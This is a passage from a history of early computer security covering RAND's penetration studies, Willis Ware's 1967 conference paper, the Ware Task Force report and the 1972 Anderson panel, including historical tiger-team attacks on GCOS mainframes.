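RAND, SDC's former parent, went further and attacked time-sharing systems for the government. MacKenzie and Pottinger mention this work in only one sentence, saying that RAND had done some penetration studies of early systems by the 1967 conference. If so, these may be the earliest computer break-ins to meet the full definition of a penetration test, including a sponsor who wanted the results.

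That sentence leaves out which computers were attacked, who attacked them, whether the teams had accounts or program listings, how long they took and what they achieved. MacKenzie and Pottinger warn that much of the detail of computer security's history remains classified, so the reports may still exist in closed files. Some of the work may also have been informal and never written up.

Willis Ware, then a senior member of RAND's computer science department, later called the operating systems of the 1960s "Swiss cheese in terms of security loopholes". The remark suggests that attackers found plenty of ways in, but he made it years later and about a whole decade of systems, so it doesn't show how any particular test turned out. The claim that RAND tested systems for the government is credible, but better evidence is needed to say how often its teams succeeded before 1967.

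### Atlantic City, April 1967

Ware discussed the subject publicly in a paper he presented at the Spring Joint Computer Conference, one of the computer industry's main meetings. The conference was held in Atlantic City from 17 to 19 April 1967, though some accounts wrongly date his session to 1968.

Ware began with a shared computer with remote users and mapped where information could leak from it. His diagram became famous, and later writers often copied it. An eavesdropper could tap the communication lines or pick up radiation from the equipment. A thief could copy or steal files. The system's own operators could load a version of the operating system without its protections, and its programmers could leave themselves what Ware called a private "in", now known as a trap door. Hardware and software could also fail without an attack, as the CTSS text editor had.

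Ware treated military secrecy and civilian privacy as closely related problems that called for similar technical precautions. The military could discipline its users more easily, however, because they answered to a common authority, whereas the customers of a commercial network might not, and the threat of punishment might not deter them. He also asked whether a foreign intelligence service might one day find a civilian network worth attacking.

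Bernard Peters spoke next, openly as an NSA employee. This was unusual, since the agency was so secretive that people in the industry joked its initials stood for "No Such Agency". The NSA had concluded that neither the universities' systems nor the new commercial products could adequately protect secrets on a large shared computer with remote terminals.

Peters said that users' programs "must be considered to be hostile", so he wanted memory protection to stop improper reading as well as improper writing. The Q-32's hardware could not prevent either.

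He also wanted the operating system, which he called the monitor, to guard against its operators as well as the users at remote terminals. An appropriate authority had to approve the monitor before use. This would be a security officer in the armed services and the management in a business. "Who can tell who is in charge in a university?" he added.

Peters proposed keeping the critical part of the monitor small because nobody could check a huge program well enough to convince the authority. He was especially concerned with interrupts, the signals that stop a user's program and give control to the monitor. Just after an interrupt, the monitor's code can reach any part of memory. Peters wanted that code to limit the monitor's own access as soon as it reasonably could, so that only a few well-tested pieces ever ran without restriction. Someone would have to certify that the code receiving the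 interrupts was free of errors for every possible input and timing. He thought a properly designed monitor would probably cost at most 10 per cent more than one that was barely adequate for running several programs at once.

That estimate looks optimistic, since he did little more than sketch how to build such a monitor. Testing alone could hardly meet his standard, because nobody can try every input at every moment. Reasoning about every case is more feasible when the code is small.

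A small, flawless core would not have prevented the two leaks at MIT. CTSS had memory protection, and its first supervisor took up only about 22 kilobytes. Scherr got the passwords through the printing service, and everyone else got them because of a text editor. Peters's approach would have helped only if the designers had recognised that the printing service and the editor could also expose secrets, and had either checked them as carefully as the core or kept them away from the password file.

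### Petersen and Turn's table

Ware left the detailed countermeasures to two RAND colleagues, Harold Petersen and Rein Turn. Their paper, *System Implications of Information Privacy*, included a table showing which types of countermeasure worked against which threats.

Petersen and Turn separated accidents from deliberate attacks, and attackers who only listened from those who entered the system. An intruder could browse through files he had no right to see, masquerade as another user with a stolen password, use a trap door, or search the memory for data left by an earlier program. He could also attach his own terminal to the line and slip in messages while the real user was connected but idle, which Petersen and Turn called "between lines" entry. In "piggy-back" entry, he intercepted a user's messages and changed or replaced them on their way to the computer.

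The countermeasures included passwords and other access controls, memory protection, encryption, monitoring for suspicious activity, and measures to ensure that the hardware, software and staff could be trusted. No single measure was enough. A password does not stop an eavesdropper from reading traffic on the line. Encryption can make that traffic useless to him, but it does not keep out an intruder who has a valid password.

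The incidents at MIT and SDC fit this scheme fairly well. Licklider was masquerading when he logged in as Fano. Daley was monitoring for threats, with little equipment, when he noticed a name on the printer that should not have been there. The Q-32's staff also tried to monitor their users, but without memory protection the users could reach the audit files. One defence often depends on another, so someone who checks countermeasures one at a time can easily overestimate how secure a system is.

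### How "penetration" became the word

In 1965 the participants at SDC's conference had asked for studies in "breaking" protection. Two years later, all the speakers in Atlantic City used some form of the word "penetration". Ware warned that people would deliberately try to penetrate shared systems, Peters described what a "penetrating program" might obtain, and Petersen and Turn listed "deliberate penetration" among the threats to privacy. The terminology was not yet entirely consistent, since Petersen and Turn also wrote of "infiltration".

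In these papers penetration meant a hostile act by a spy or a dishonest user, not yet a test. MacKenzie and Pottinger call RAND's earlier work "penetration studies", but they were writing in 1997, and RAND's staff may have called it something else at the time. The session gave specialists a common word for the attack, which they could later apply to attacks they carried out themselves. Ware was soon using the word in a military setting, after he became chairman of the Defense Department's task force on the security of shared computers in October 1967.

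## The Ware Task Force, 1967 to 1970

By 1967 a defence contractor in St. Louis was using an IBM mainframe for classified work on a fighter aircraft. The company wanted extra income from the machine, so it asked the Defense Department for permission to sell computer time to local businesses, which would use remote terminals while the classified work continued. The department had no policy for such requests.

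This is the usual account of why the department set up a task force on computer security. Willis Ware, the task force's chairman, described a broader problem in his preface to its report and did not mention the company. Ware wrote that the government was buying more and more shared computers, and that both contractors and military commands were increasingly worried about security. A group called the Research Security Administrators sent a position paper to the Pentagon's director for security policy. Because the paper raised technical questions, it went on to the department's research and engineering office. In June 1967 a deputy director asked ARPA to form a task force to recommend hardware and software safeguards.

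After discussions with people from universities and industry over the summer and autumn, the task force was in place by October and first met in November. In *Willis H. Ware*, a 2010 interview, Ware told Walden that ARPA had asked RAND to have him chair the study. The task force worked under the formal authority of the Defense Science Board, which advised the Pentagon on technical questions.

The department had no policy for St. Louis, but Ware wrote in a memorandum that went to the board with the finished report that existing security directives prohibited shared computers. He wanted the department to change this at once so that contractors and military centres could gain experience. A few agencies already had such experience, and the task force consulted representatives of systems at the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

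### Who sat on the task force, and who wrote the report

The steering group had eleven members. Ware and his deputy, J. Patrick Haverty, came from RAND, and two others came from SDC. The rest worked for Lockheed, Case Western Reserve University, the NSA, the CIA, ARPA and two Pentagon offices.

Two panels did much of the detailed work. Jerome Moskowitz of the NSA chaired the Policy Panel, whose members came mostly from government but included Ronald Wigington of Chemical Abstracts Service, which indexes chemistry research. Edward Glaser of Case Western chaired the Technical Panel. Its members included Jerome Saltzer of MIT, Charles Blair of IBM, Daniel Edwards of the NSA and James Anderson, who later wrote the Air Force panel's report.

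All the members took part as individuals, so their recommendations were not government policy. Ware wrote the first draft, which they criticised and changed. Thomas Chittenden of the NSA then rewrote the entire document, and Ware produced the final version.

The report went through three drafts, but its parts can still be traced to different writers and panels. Wade Holland of RAND wrote the first version of the introduction and portions of Part A, on the nature of the problem, using material from Ware and others. Part B, on policy, is mostly the Policy Panel's last paper. Part C, on technology, comes mainly from two papers by the Technical Panel, with additions from Glaser's letters. Ware wrote Part D, on management, and borrowed ideas from security documents for two of the working intelligence systems. Ware and Arthur Bushkin of Lockheed drafted an appendix on access rules, which Bushkin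 then extended with Robert Balzer of RAND.

Each panel wrote its own chapter on certification, and the two chapters differ on who or what should attack the machine.

### What a user may program

The task force sorted shared computers into four types according to how much programming they allowed.

On a file-query system, the user can only run ready-made programs. He may run several in sequence and supply values, such as a date or an airfield, but he cannot change the programs. On an interpretive system, he can write instructions, but another program, the interpreter, carries them out, so he never controls the machine directly. A compiler system translates his program into machine instructions and runs it, but he may use only a limited language and a compiler that somebody has checked. On a full programming system, he can write in any language, including the machine's own, and can create new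 languages and install compilers for them.

Adams, the officer with only a Secret clearance, could use a file-query system to look up supply flights, but not to write the Trojan horse that copied Baker's Top Secret assessment. On a full programming system, he could write it in an afternoon. The Technical Panel was particularly worried about assembly language, which gives a programmer close control of the processor. A user could write instructions that looked harmless to anyone checking them but built harmful instructions when they ran.

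The panel therefore recommended memory-protection circuits for the first three types and made them mandatory for the fourth. It also wanted a privileged mode on every type except file-query systems.

### Accidents, spies and mobs

The report divides threats into accidental disclosure, deliberate penetration and physical attack. The task force set aside physical attack, such as mob action.

Accidental disclosure usually came from faulty hardware or software, though an operator's mistake could also cause it. A fault might mix one user's data with another's or change a file's classification. Deliberate penetration was a covert attempt to get information from the system, use the system to the attacker's advantage, or make it unreliable for its legitimate users.

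The task force took much of its discussion of spies from Petersen and Turn's 1967 paper, including the example of an outsider who secretly attaches a terminal to the line. He could intercept a user's sign-off signal, cancel it and continue in that user's name. The task force called this active infiltration, as opposed to passive eavesdropping, and used the same term for a legitimate user who exceeded his rights.

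The task force also described an agent on the staff who might steal files, leave a trap door for later, or disrupt the system in ways that looked accidental. He might also do nothing covert and simply learn how the facility worked.

In a footnote, the task force defined a trap door broadly, as any opportunity to get round the controls through a quirk of the software, hardware or procedures. By this definition, MIT's printing service was a trap door when it gave Allan Scherr the password file, although nobody had built it to let him in. The task force expected most deliberate attacks to need both a design mistake and somebody well placed to use it. Weaknesses that seemed tolerable separately could be serious in combination, so it was not enough to examine the locks, the programs and the staff one at a time.

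### Why nobody could test everything

The task force held that an operating system was too large and complex to test under every conceivable set of conditions, so a rare combination of users' actions might set off behaviour that no one had anticipated.

Suppose a program's behaviour depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a file is open or a tape is rewinding. These can combine in about 1.1 trillion ways. A tester who tried a thousand combinations a second would need nearly 35 years to try them all, even without varying the order of events. An operating system of the 1960s had far more than 40 conditions, and the task force expected programmers to change it frequently, so the tests would soon be out of date.

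The task force thought the most serious risk in system software was probably incomplete design, which left loopholes the designers had not foreseen. Tests based on the design would tend to miss these, because the people who wrote the tests would share the designers' assumptions.

Even a correct operating system could leak information if the circuit that enforced memory bounds failed. Designers could add a second mechanism to check the first, but both might fail together. The Technical Panel wanted the machine to give a known response to every possible instruction, including bit patterns that had no defined meaning, because a user might find one that bypassed the protection.

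### The answer to St. Louis

The task force based its main conclusions on a distinction between closed and open environments. In a closed environment, all users have clearances and work at guarded terminals connected by protected lines. An open environment also includes users without clearances, at unguarded terminals on unprotected lines.

In his memorandum to the board, Ware reported that existing technology could make a system acceptably secure in a closed environment but not in an open one. He advised against putting classified information on an open system unless its owners could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure. The businesses in St. Louis would have had uncleared staff at ordinary terminals, so the task force's answer to the contractor was no, at least while the classified work was running.

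The contractor could still have used the machine for the two groups at different times. The Technical Panel described how to switch between them. The staff would disconnect or erase the classified disks, log everyone off and disconnect terminals in places not cleared for the next session. They would load any special software the new session needed and run blank paper through the printers. They would also have to protect or change the printer ribbons, which might hold impressions of the last secret document. This would interrupt everyone's work, and the task force thought a second computer might sometimes be cheaper.

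Adams and Baker are a harder case. Adams may not read Top Secret files, and a fault could show him one even in what might seem to be a closed environment, where both users have clearances and the terminals and lines are guarded. The panel wanted the designer to estimate the probability of such a leak and the responsible official to decide whether to accept it. If the official thought the probability too high, everyone using the machine at the same time would need clearance to the same level. The closed environment therefore only partly solved the multilevel problem.

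Ware reported that closed systems could acceptably resist "internal subversion", yet the Technical Panel wrote that nobody could verify that a large software system was free of errors. The two statements are compatible only if the security of closed systems depended largely on clearances and guards. These would keep most spies away from the terminals, but the system would still rely on unverified software to stop a spy who had clearance.

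The report is also less absolute about open systems than the memorandum. The Technical Panel could not guarantee that its safeguards would be sufficient for open systems in general, but it suggested that experience with closed systems and "extremely objective and stringent testing" might establish that they were adequate for a particular one. That judgment would depend heavily on the testers, and the two panels' chapters on certification had to explain what testers should do.

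### Three rounds of certification

The Policy Panel wanted every installation to be certified, by measurement and testing, before handling classified information. The certificate would state the highest classification the system could hold.

The panel proposed three kinds of certification. One of these, design certification, would establish during development that the safeguards worked as intended and were collectively good enough. An agency or special team separate from the designers, the maintenance staff and the future users would do it. Later machines of the same design would need only a check that their safeguards were present and working.

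Installation certification would take place where the computer would be used. A special team would check the equipment, the lines and the staff's procedures, since a well-designed machine could still leak secrets if the operators mixed up the tapes. The panel wanted the local security officer to take part and learn how to carry out later checks.

The system would be recertified after a malfunction, maintenance or a change, and also at intervals, possibly at the start of every shift. The officer would decide how much to test. A small repair might need only a few checks, but a major change might require repeating almost the whole installation procedure.

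The panel admitted that it could not specify the tests and inspections precisely. Ware's memorandum therefore asked for a "technical agent" that would work out methods of certification, especially for software, and then certify actual systems. He suggested giving the job to an existing agency with the right skills, possibly the NSA. He also liked the idea of a new contractor-run agency that would serve all the armed forces. He wrote that the need was immediate but that such a body would be hard to create at short notice.

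RAND soon published a slightly modified version of the report without the task force's memorandum. Ware's 1979 foreword describes this as a minor change, but only the memorandum contained the task force's recommendations to the board. Readers of the RAND version could learn how certification should work, but not that the task force wanted a special body to carry it out.

### A calculation for faults

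The Technical Panel suggested a more mathematical procedure for design certification. Examiners would list every piece of hardware and software on which security depended. For each one, they would work out how it operated, what other parts it relied on, how it could fail, how likely it was to fail and what would happen if it did. They would then combine the results to estimate the probability that the system would leak secrets or let in an intruder.

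This works reasonably well for components that wear out. If a bounds register has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, and an independent circuit that checks it has the same chance, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. This is partly why the panel wanted duplicate safeguards throughout the system.

The calculation does not work against a deliberate attacker. The odds against a chance double failure are irrelevant if Adams knows a sequence of commands that gets past both safeguards. The examiners' list might help them find the flaw, but if they miss it, their estimate will be far too low. The panel knew the method had limits and called it almost impossible to identify every way a system could fail.

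### What the task force wrote about attacking a system

The Policy Panel's chapter on certification contains one direct reference to testing by attack. The panel formally recommended only inspections and tests by expert technical staff. In the comment below the recommendation, it added that an outside group should do some of this work and that, where the information was sensitive enough, the testers should make some unannounced "deliberate diagnostic attempts at penetration". The chapter's section on recertification mentions a search for loopholes but does not describe how to conduct one.

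The panel did not explain why the attacks should be unannounced, but a surprise attack would show whether anyone noticed a break-in on an ordinary day. Operators who know that a team is coming will probably watch the console and the logs more carefully than usual.

The Technical Panel's chapter on certification describes an attacking program that runs as if it belonged to an ordinary user, tries to violate the security controls and checks that the system responds correctly each time. It also tests the equipment that controls a channel by sending some of its information out along the channel and back. If any attempt succeeds, the system must immediately stop giving information to its users until someone has investigated.

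Such a program could run many times a day, which no human team could do, but it could try only the tricks its author had thought of. It would detect a safeguard that was broken or that a programmer had switched off, but would be much less likely to find a new loophole.

It also meant that an agent who knew how to cause an error could shut down the whole system whenever he wanted, as the Policy Panel noted. The panel therefore let the security officer choose whether to close the system, keep it running under his own supervision, or, in an emergency, bypass every security check. In a command centre, where delay might mean disaster, he might reasonably choose to risk a leak.

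The strongest passage on human attackers is in a short discussion of overall problems at the end of Part C, outside both certification chapters. "Security Controls for Computer Systems" states there that designers of shared systems had learned from experience that users found unforeseen ways of "chaining together actions", sometimes with disastrous results. Certification therefore had to include a phase that "deliberately attempts to penetrate our best designs". The people who carried it out had to be technically competent and could neither belong nor answer to the design group or the operating agency.

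The reasoning is sound, and SDC's trainees had shown the same thing on the Q-32. The independence rule is stricter than the Policy Panel's request for some outside testing. A designer has an interest in hearing that the design is safe, and an operating agency waiting to use the machine has an interest in hearing it soon. Under this rule, neither could choose a lenient team or order a troublesome one to stop.

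The report's Policy Panel also wanted an independent group to keep watching the system after it went into service, and listed "continuously probing" it for vulnerabilities among the group's duties. The panel did not say whether probing meant attempting break-ins, or reading logs and trying passwords.

### Did the report found penetration testing?

Penetration testing seems to predate the Ware report, although popular histories sometimes credit the report with founding it. The request for break-ins at SDC's 1965 conference came before the task force existed, and so did RAND's penetration studies, if MacKenzie and Pottinger are right about them.

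The task force also did not provide a method of attack. The relevant passages require testers to be skilled and independent, but don't specify whether they should have accounts or program listings, how long they should spend, or what would count as success. The report mentions many possible targets, such as undefined instructions and leftover data on disks, but gives no procedure for choosing among them.

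The argument for human attackers also rests on designers' general experience rather than on the results of a particular test. Ware and others at RAND may have had such results in mind. In the preface to his memoir, *RAND and the Information Evolution* (2008), Ware explained that RAND's computer department had never documented many of its activities and that most of the letters and internal memoranda about others had since vanished. The missing penetration studies may be among those activities.

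A few specialists had already asked for penetration testing or tried it. The task force proposed making it a compulsory part of approving a computer for secret work, which is one of the earliest known proposals of that kind. Its members did not test a system themselves, and in 1970 the technical agent meant to develop the procedures was still only a suggestion.

### Secrecy and influence

The task force delivered its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, on 11 February 1970, classified Confidential. The opening note describes the classification as a precaution, because government agencies had helped write the report and readers might take it for official policy. According to the note, all the information used in the report was available from a well-stocked technical library or a computer expert.

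The department's research agency declassified the report on 10 October 1975, and RAND reissued it in October 1979. In a June 2000 e-mail, Ware recalled that it had stayed classified for nine years, until 1979. But his foreword to the reissue gives the exact 1975 date, so he had probably confused the declassification with the reissue.

Historians commonly trace the field of computer security to this report and to the Atlantic City session of 1967. Ware similarly wrote in his e-mail that the report had launched computer security in the Defense Department, and later elsewhere, because it was so widely distributed. But in the 1979 foreword he had explained that its classification confined it largely to defence agencies and their contractors, and that civil agencies and most of industry generally could not get it. The report could therefore reach most civilian specialists only indirectly for its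 first five years. Ware described its influence more cautiously in the foreword, writing that ideas and an occasional diagram "gradually seeped" into the technical literature.

The report proposed several specific safeguards. Roger Schell, an Air Force officer who took up the problem in the early 1970s, said that it offered almost no solutions, which is too harsh as a description of the whole document. The Technical Panel recommended running as much of the operating system as possible without special privileges and erasing memory before another program could use it. It also recommended recording every attempt to open a forbidden file and showing the user only an innocuous reply such as "File not found", which would not confirm that the file existed. Bushkin and Balzer's appendix turned the military's complicated access rules into a formal language that a computer could process.

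Schell's complaint is much stronger when applied to malicious users. Nearly all these controls depended on an operating system that the task force admitted nobody could verify. For an open environment, the task force advised keeping secrets off the machine, and it left the methods of certification to an agent that did not yet exist. That was honest advice in 1970, but it was little use to a commander who needed cleared and uncleared people on one computer.

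Ware told Walden that the study had laid the foundation for later work by the Air Force and ARPA. The membership lists support his claim, since Anderson served on the Technical Panel and then on the Air Force study. But the two reports differ on what an attack can prove. The Technical Panel wanted penetration attempts to "establish confidence" in a system's controls, whereas Anderson wrote in 1972 that a failed attempt gave no grounds for certifying the system.

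## The tiger teams and the Anderson panel, 1970 to 1972

The Ware task force had wanted skilled outsiders to attack a computer before anyone trusted it with secrets. By 1972 several teams had broken into computers for government and industry sponsors, and people in the field called them tiger teams.

The term "tiger team" came from aerospace engineering and had no special connection with security. In 1964, four specialists from NASA, the Air Force and two aerospace companies published a discussion of how to manage the development of new vehicles, including how to make equipment reliable on a short schedule. Walter Williams of NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center defined a tiger team as a group of "undomesticated and uninhibited technical specialists" who would track down every possible source of failure in part of a spacecraft. The engineers who helped bring the damaged Apollo 13 home in 1970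 also became known as a tiger team.

It is unclear how the term "tiger team" reached computing. One of Williams's co-authors was an Air Force general who worked on ballistic missiles, so the term may have spread through the Air Force. Anderson still put it in quotation marks in his 1972 report to the Air Force, which suggests that it was fairly new there.

The job also changed. Williams wanted his specialists to find every source of failure, but a team attacking a computer could succeed by finding one way in. Anderson complained that even if the owner fixed every flaw a team had found, nobody could be sure there were no others.

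### A Pentagon computer for people without clearances

The Air Force Data Services Center, in the Pentagon, encouraged its users to write their own programs. It wanted to handle everything from unclassified to Secret work on one machine and let people with no clearance program it from remote terminals. The Ware task force called this kind of arrangement a full programming system in an open environment, and had advised against putting classified information on one.

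Adams, the officer who planned supply flights, had a Secret clearance, but the center wanted to admit people whom nobody had investigated. With the machines then on sale, even its unclassified terminals needed protected cipher equipment. Anderson estimated that a vault would cost perhaps $35,000 to $50,000, or $3.5 million to $5 million for a hundred terminals. He wanted the Air Force to develop a secure terminal that would work in an ordinary office and cost about $3,000.

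### Anderson's six steps

Early in 1971 the Air Force hired Anderson's company to study the security of its time-sharing system at the Pentagon. Later accounts credit him with describing an attack in that study as a sequence of six steps:

1. Find a vulnerability that an attacker can exploit.
2. Design an attack around it.
3. Test the attack.
4. Take over a communication line that somebody is using.
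5. Enter the attack.
6. Use the access to collect information.

The attacker does most of the work before he touches the target. He can test on another computer of the same type, where a mistake won't alert anyone. If he takes over a line in use, he doesn't need an account, and the system will attribute his actions to the person who logged on.

The six-step sequence more likely comes from the 1971 study than from Anderson's better-known 1972 report. The two are easy to confuse because Anderson also wrote, in the first volume of the 1972 report, of finding an exploitable vulnerability and designing an attack around it. But his appendix on penetration techniques, in the second volume, contains a worked attack and no six-step list. The fourth step also fits an outsider better than the main concern in 1972, a malicious user who already has a terminal and an account.

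### Breaking out of FORTRAN

The worked example in the 1972 appendix is the most detailed public account of an early attack exercise against GCOS III, Honeywell's operating system. The target was an HIS 635 computer that supported general programming. Anderson did not name the site, the sponsor or the attackers, or say how long they took.

The site's operators knew that unrestricted programming was dangerous, so they had stopped ordinary terminal users from writing in assembly language but still allowed the simpler BASIC and FORTRAN. They removed FORTRAN's facilities for reading and writing files because they lacked the resources to check them. They also removed its subroutines, the separate blocks of code that a program can call, because a user might have used them to get around the restrictions.

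An attacker at a terminal therefore had to escape from the language before he could exploit a flaw in GCOS. The team concentrated on FORTRAN because its programs ran as machine code, while most BASIC instructions were interpreted by another program that kept control of the machine.

FORTRAN's GO TO statement makes a program jump to another line. In a computed GO TO, the program chooses its destination from a list, and the system checked that the choice was on the list. In an assigned GO TO, a variable holds the destination, and the compiler did not distinguish such a variable from an ordinary whole number.

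A computer stores both numbers and instructions as patterns of bits. The attackers chose a number whose pattern was also a jump instruction, stored it in a variable and made the program jump to that variable. The processor then executed the number as an instruction and jumped to a table of other numbers that were also instructions. This let the attackers run their own machine code, which the operators had tried to prevent.

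The attackers got the passwords from memory that GCOS had failed to erase. When a user asked for a file, GCOS searched its master catalogue of users, doing some of this work in memory belonging to the user's program. The attackers asked for files under false names, beginning with 0, 1 and 2. To check each name, GCOS had to read the part of the catalogue where the name would have been. It then returned an error message but left that part of the catalogue, including users' names and passwords, where the attackers could read it.

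The attack left no trace, according to Anderson, and someone with the passwords could pose as any other user. GCOS did not treat a false name as suspicious because users had legitimate reasons to enter one. For instance, a user creating a new file had to give a name that wasn't yet in the catalogue.

The Ware task force had ranked systems with a limited language and a checked compiler as easier to protect than those that allowed any programming. The FORTRAN attack is consistent with this ranking, but it shows how much the protection depended on the checking, because the operators had closed several routes but missed one statement.

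The attackers were evidently familiar with GCOS and had tried some of their ideas on an HIS 635 at another site. Anderson thought that listings of an operating system would speed up an attacker's work many times over. He did not think the listings were essential, because an attacker could call each system function in turn and inspect the memory afterwards.

The Air Force approved the volume, including the attackers' FORTRAN programs, for public release. The less specific Ware report was still classified Confidential at the time.

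### Other ways in

Anderson described several other kinds of attack, mostly without naming the systems. Many computers disconnected a user after three wrong passwords. On several of them, a user could interrupt the error message as it printed, and the computer would accept another attempt without counting the failed one. A program making one attempt every five seconds could try all 17,576 possible three-letter passwords in about a day.

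A more elaborate attack exploited a system that checked addresses in a request if they were in the user's memory, but not if they were in its own. The attacker put a jump instruction in one of the processor's registers and made a request that caused the system to save the registers in its own memory. He then made another request and gave the address of the saved instruction. The system executed the instruction and jumped back to the attacker's program while still in supervisor state, so the program had all the privileges of that state.

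Roger Schell, the Air Force major who managed the study, identified an attack based on timing. Many computers could copy data to a file while a program did something else. A user could start repeatedly copying the part of his program's memory where GCOS would briefly place its catalogue, and then make the request that brought the catalogue there. The obvious repair for the flaw that the FORTRAN attack exploited was to have GCOS erase that memory immediately afterwards, but by then the user might already have a copy.

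### GCOS in the command network, and OS/360

Besides the worked example, Anderson mentioned "a number of security penetration exercises" that had succeeded against GCOS III. He did not name the sponsors or teams, or give dates.

Later accounts name two other targets, IBM's OS/360 and the version of GCOS for the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS), which linked American commanders with their forces. Anderson's first volume describes no exercise against either, but it explains why both were likely to be vulnerable. WWMCCS used Honeywell's 6000 series, whose operating system had major flaws that a user could exploit by programming. The panel wrote that local repairs could not make up for the system's lack of unified security principles. The forces had already restricted how they used WWMCCS because they did not trust its security.

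OS/360 ran on machines that protected each block of memory with a numerical key. According to the second volume, the operating system could use key zero, which opened every block, so a mistake in its privileged code could expose any user's data. Attackers had good reason to look for such a mistake, but we cannot tell from this who attacked OS/360, what access they had or how long they needed.

Anderson gave more exact figures for another exercise but did not name the system. After a team had broken into a large system, its user and manufacturer spent six months and between 10 and 15 man-years making and testing more than 250 changes. A second team, which may have had the benefit of the first team's experience, then broke in with less than one man-week of effort.

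### Did every attempt succeed?

Anderson wrote that "none of the known tiger team efforts has failed to date". MacKenzie and Pottinger repeat the claim in their history, and a journalist wrote in the early 1980s that government teams had succeeded in every attempt for more than a decade.

In his second volume, Anderson wrote a little more cautiously that attempts to certify systems by penetration had "generally" led to a refusal. The two statements can both be true, since the authorities might have approved a system despite a break-in, or a team might have found only a minor flaw. But the difference is a reason not to treat the perfect record as an exact count.

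The word "known" also matters because failed attempts were less likely to become known, even to a panel with members from the NSA and SDC, who were well placed to hear about exercises. A sponsor who agreed with Anderson that a failed attack did not justify certifying a system would have had little to report. Secrecy could also have kept failures from becoming known. Neither volume gives the number of attempts or describes a register in which teams had to record them.

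Without that number, it is hard to judge how impressive the record was. Ten independent attempts, each with a 74 per cent chance of success, would all succeed about one time in twenty. The actual attempts were probably not independent. The HIS 635 and the 6000 series both ran GCOS, so teams attacking different machines might have exploited the same weakness.

Anderson described the targets as standard commercial systems and systems to which somebody had supposedly added security, but he did not explain how sponsors chose them. According to the panel, manufacturers had dismissed deliberate attempts to take control of a machine as unrealistic in the commercial world, where most of their customers were. Success against such targets was good evidence that the Air Force could not safely buy a standard computer and open it to uncleared programmers, but much weaker evidence about a system designed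 to resist attack. The Air Force was about to test Multics, one of the better candidates for such a system.

The technical details are more convincing than the tiger teams' record of success. Readers of the appendix could check that GCOS left passwords in a user's area of memory, a flaw that would have been serious even if other teams had failed to break in.

Some RAND analysts thought more highly of tiger teams than Anderson did. They thought their own exercises had shown that penetration was a practical way to evaluate safeguards, and they recommended more of it. The disagreement was partly about purpose. A team could show an owner that a particular safeguard did not work, as RAND wanted, but it could not certify the whole system, as the Air Force needed.

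### Schell's panel

Schell worked at the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division near Boston, which developed command and information systems. In February 1972 he commissioned a panel to plan the research that would give the Air Force a secure multilevel computer. He later became a colonel and then president of Æsec, a security company. He held that post when Yost (2012) recorded his recollections in *An Interview with Roger R. Schell, Ph.D*.

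Edward Glaser of Case Western Reserve University chaired the panel. Anderson was his deputy and wrote most of the report. The other eight members included Clark Weissman of SDC, Daniel Edwards and Hilda Faust of the NSA, and Steven Lipner of MITRE, a non-profit company that advised the Air Force. Lipner also led a working group of staff officers from ten Air Force commands, who described the computers they had and the ones they wanted. The panel met six times and finished its work in September.

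Glaser, Anderson and Edwards had all served on the Ware task force's Technical Panel. Even so, the new panel wrote that the Ware report had not had its intended impact and might have done harm. The task force had listed features that a secure system needed, and a buyer could mistake a machine with all those features for a secure one.

Besides being a sponsor, Schell contributed the timing attack, and MacKenzie and Pottinger credit him with two ideas central to the panel's plan, the reference monitor and the security kernel. The panel was therefore not an independent check on his views, although its members had enough experience to reject them.

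### The malicious user

The panel thought the armed forces already knew how to keep outsiders away from a computer by locking the building, guarding the terminals and encrypting the lines. If everyone inside also had clearance for everything on the machine, the threat from users disappeared "by definition". The panel worried most about a malicious user on a machine whose users had different clearances.

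Anderson reported that people often thought it paranoid to suggest that a user might be an enemy agent. The panel's broader term avoided arguments about a user's motives.

Clearances did not actually remove the threat, as the panel partly acknowledged. It mentioned William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, two NSA employees with high clearances who had defected to the Soviet Union in 1960. The panel thought their case gave at least as much reason to worry about trusted people who changed sides as about agents who entered with a low clearance.

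The panel was fairly relaxed about accidental disclosures. Security professionals had told its members informally that shared computers disclosed secrets by accident less often than people handling paper did. The person who saw the secret was also usually harmless. An attacker, however, could cause the same fault whenever he liked and knew what to do with the result.

### What the panel thought could be saved

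The panel's estimate of $100 million a year covered only the extra cost of working around poor security, not losses from break-ins. The panel warned that spies might also be stealing information, but did not estimate the cost of that.

The arithmetic behind the estimate is confusing. A footnote attributes 40 per cent of the $347 million in annual spending, or $139 million, to these workarounds. The main text instead treats the 40 per cent as an increase over what the same work would otherwise have cost. That would make the original cost about $248 million and the increase close to $100 million, which is probably what the panel meant. The 40 per cent was a rough average of increases ranging from 10 per cent to more than 100 per cent.

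The panel asked for $29.55 million over six years: $8 million for the secure prototype, including the studies and design work behind it; $5.7 million for supporting equipment, such as the office terminal; $4.9 million for interim improvements to existing systems; and $10.95 million for longer-term research. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the proposal as an $8 million research and development programme, which counts only the prototype.

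Even this total was less than a third of the supposed annual saving. But the Air Force would also have had to replace or convert its existing computers to achieve that saving, and the plan did not include the cost of doing that everywhere.

### The price of a break-in

The panel also estimated what an enemy would have to spend. An attacker who already knew the system would need no more than a month and about $1,000 of computer time to find a flaw in almost any existing system and exploit it. The Anderson figures compare this with what the owner would pay for three kinds of improvement:

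| System | Cost to the owner | Cost to penetrate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system, unchanged | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts of the system rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Complete redesign | $10 million | "Blocked" |

By these estimates, an owner who spent $500,000 on repairs would raise the attacker's costs by only $5,000. The panel used this comparison to argue against patching.

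The figures for unchanged and repaired systems had some basis in experience. The panel allowed three months to find a new flaw in a repaired system, and the team that attacked the system with 250 changes had needed less than a week. The figures for rewritten systems were more speculative. They were also inconsistent, since the panel's text gives an upper limit of $200,000 rather than $250,000. "Blocked" was only a hope, because nobody had yet built a system that justified the term.

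### The verdict on existing computers

The panel concluded that no commercial system could safely serve users with different clearances if those users were free to write programs. It called the design of existing hardware and software "totally inadequate to withstand malicious attack".

It did allow exceptions for single-purpose systems. A machine that only answered queries or passed on messages could serve users with different clearances, provided that trustworthy people with clearances had written its software and nobody used it for general programming. Adams could safely look up his flights on such a machine while Baker worked on her Top Secret assessment. The remaining danger was a trap door in the underlying software.

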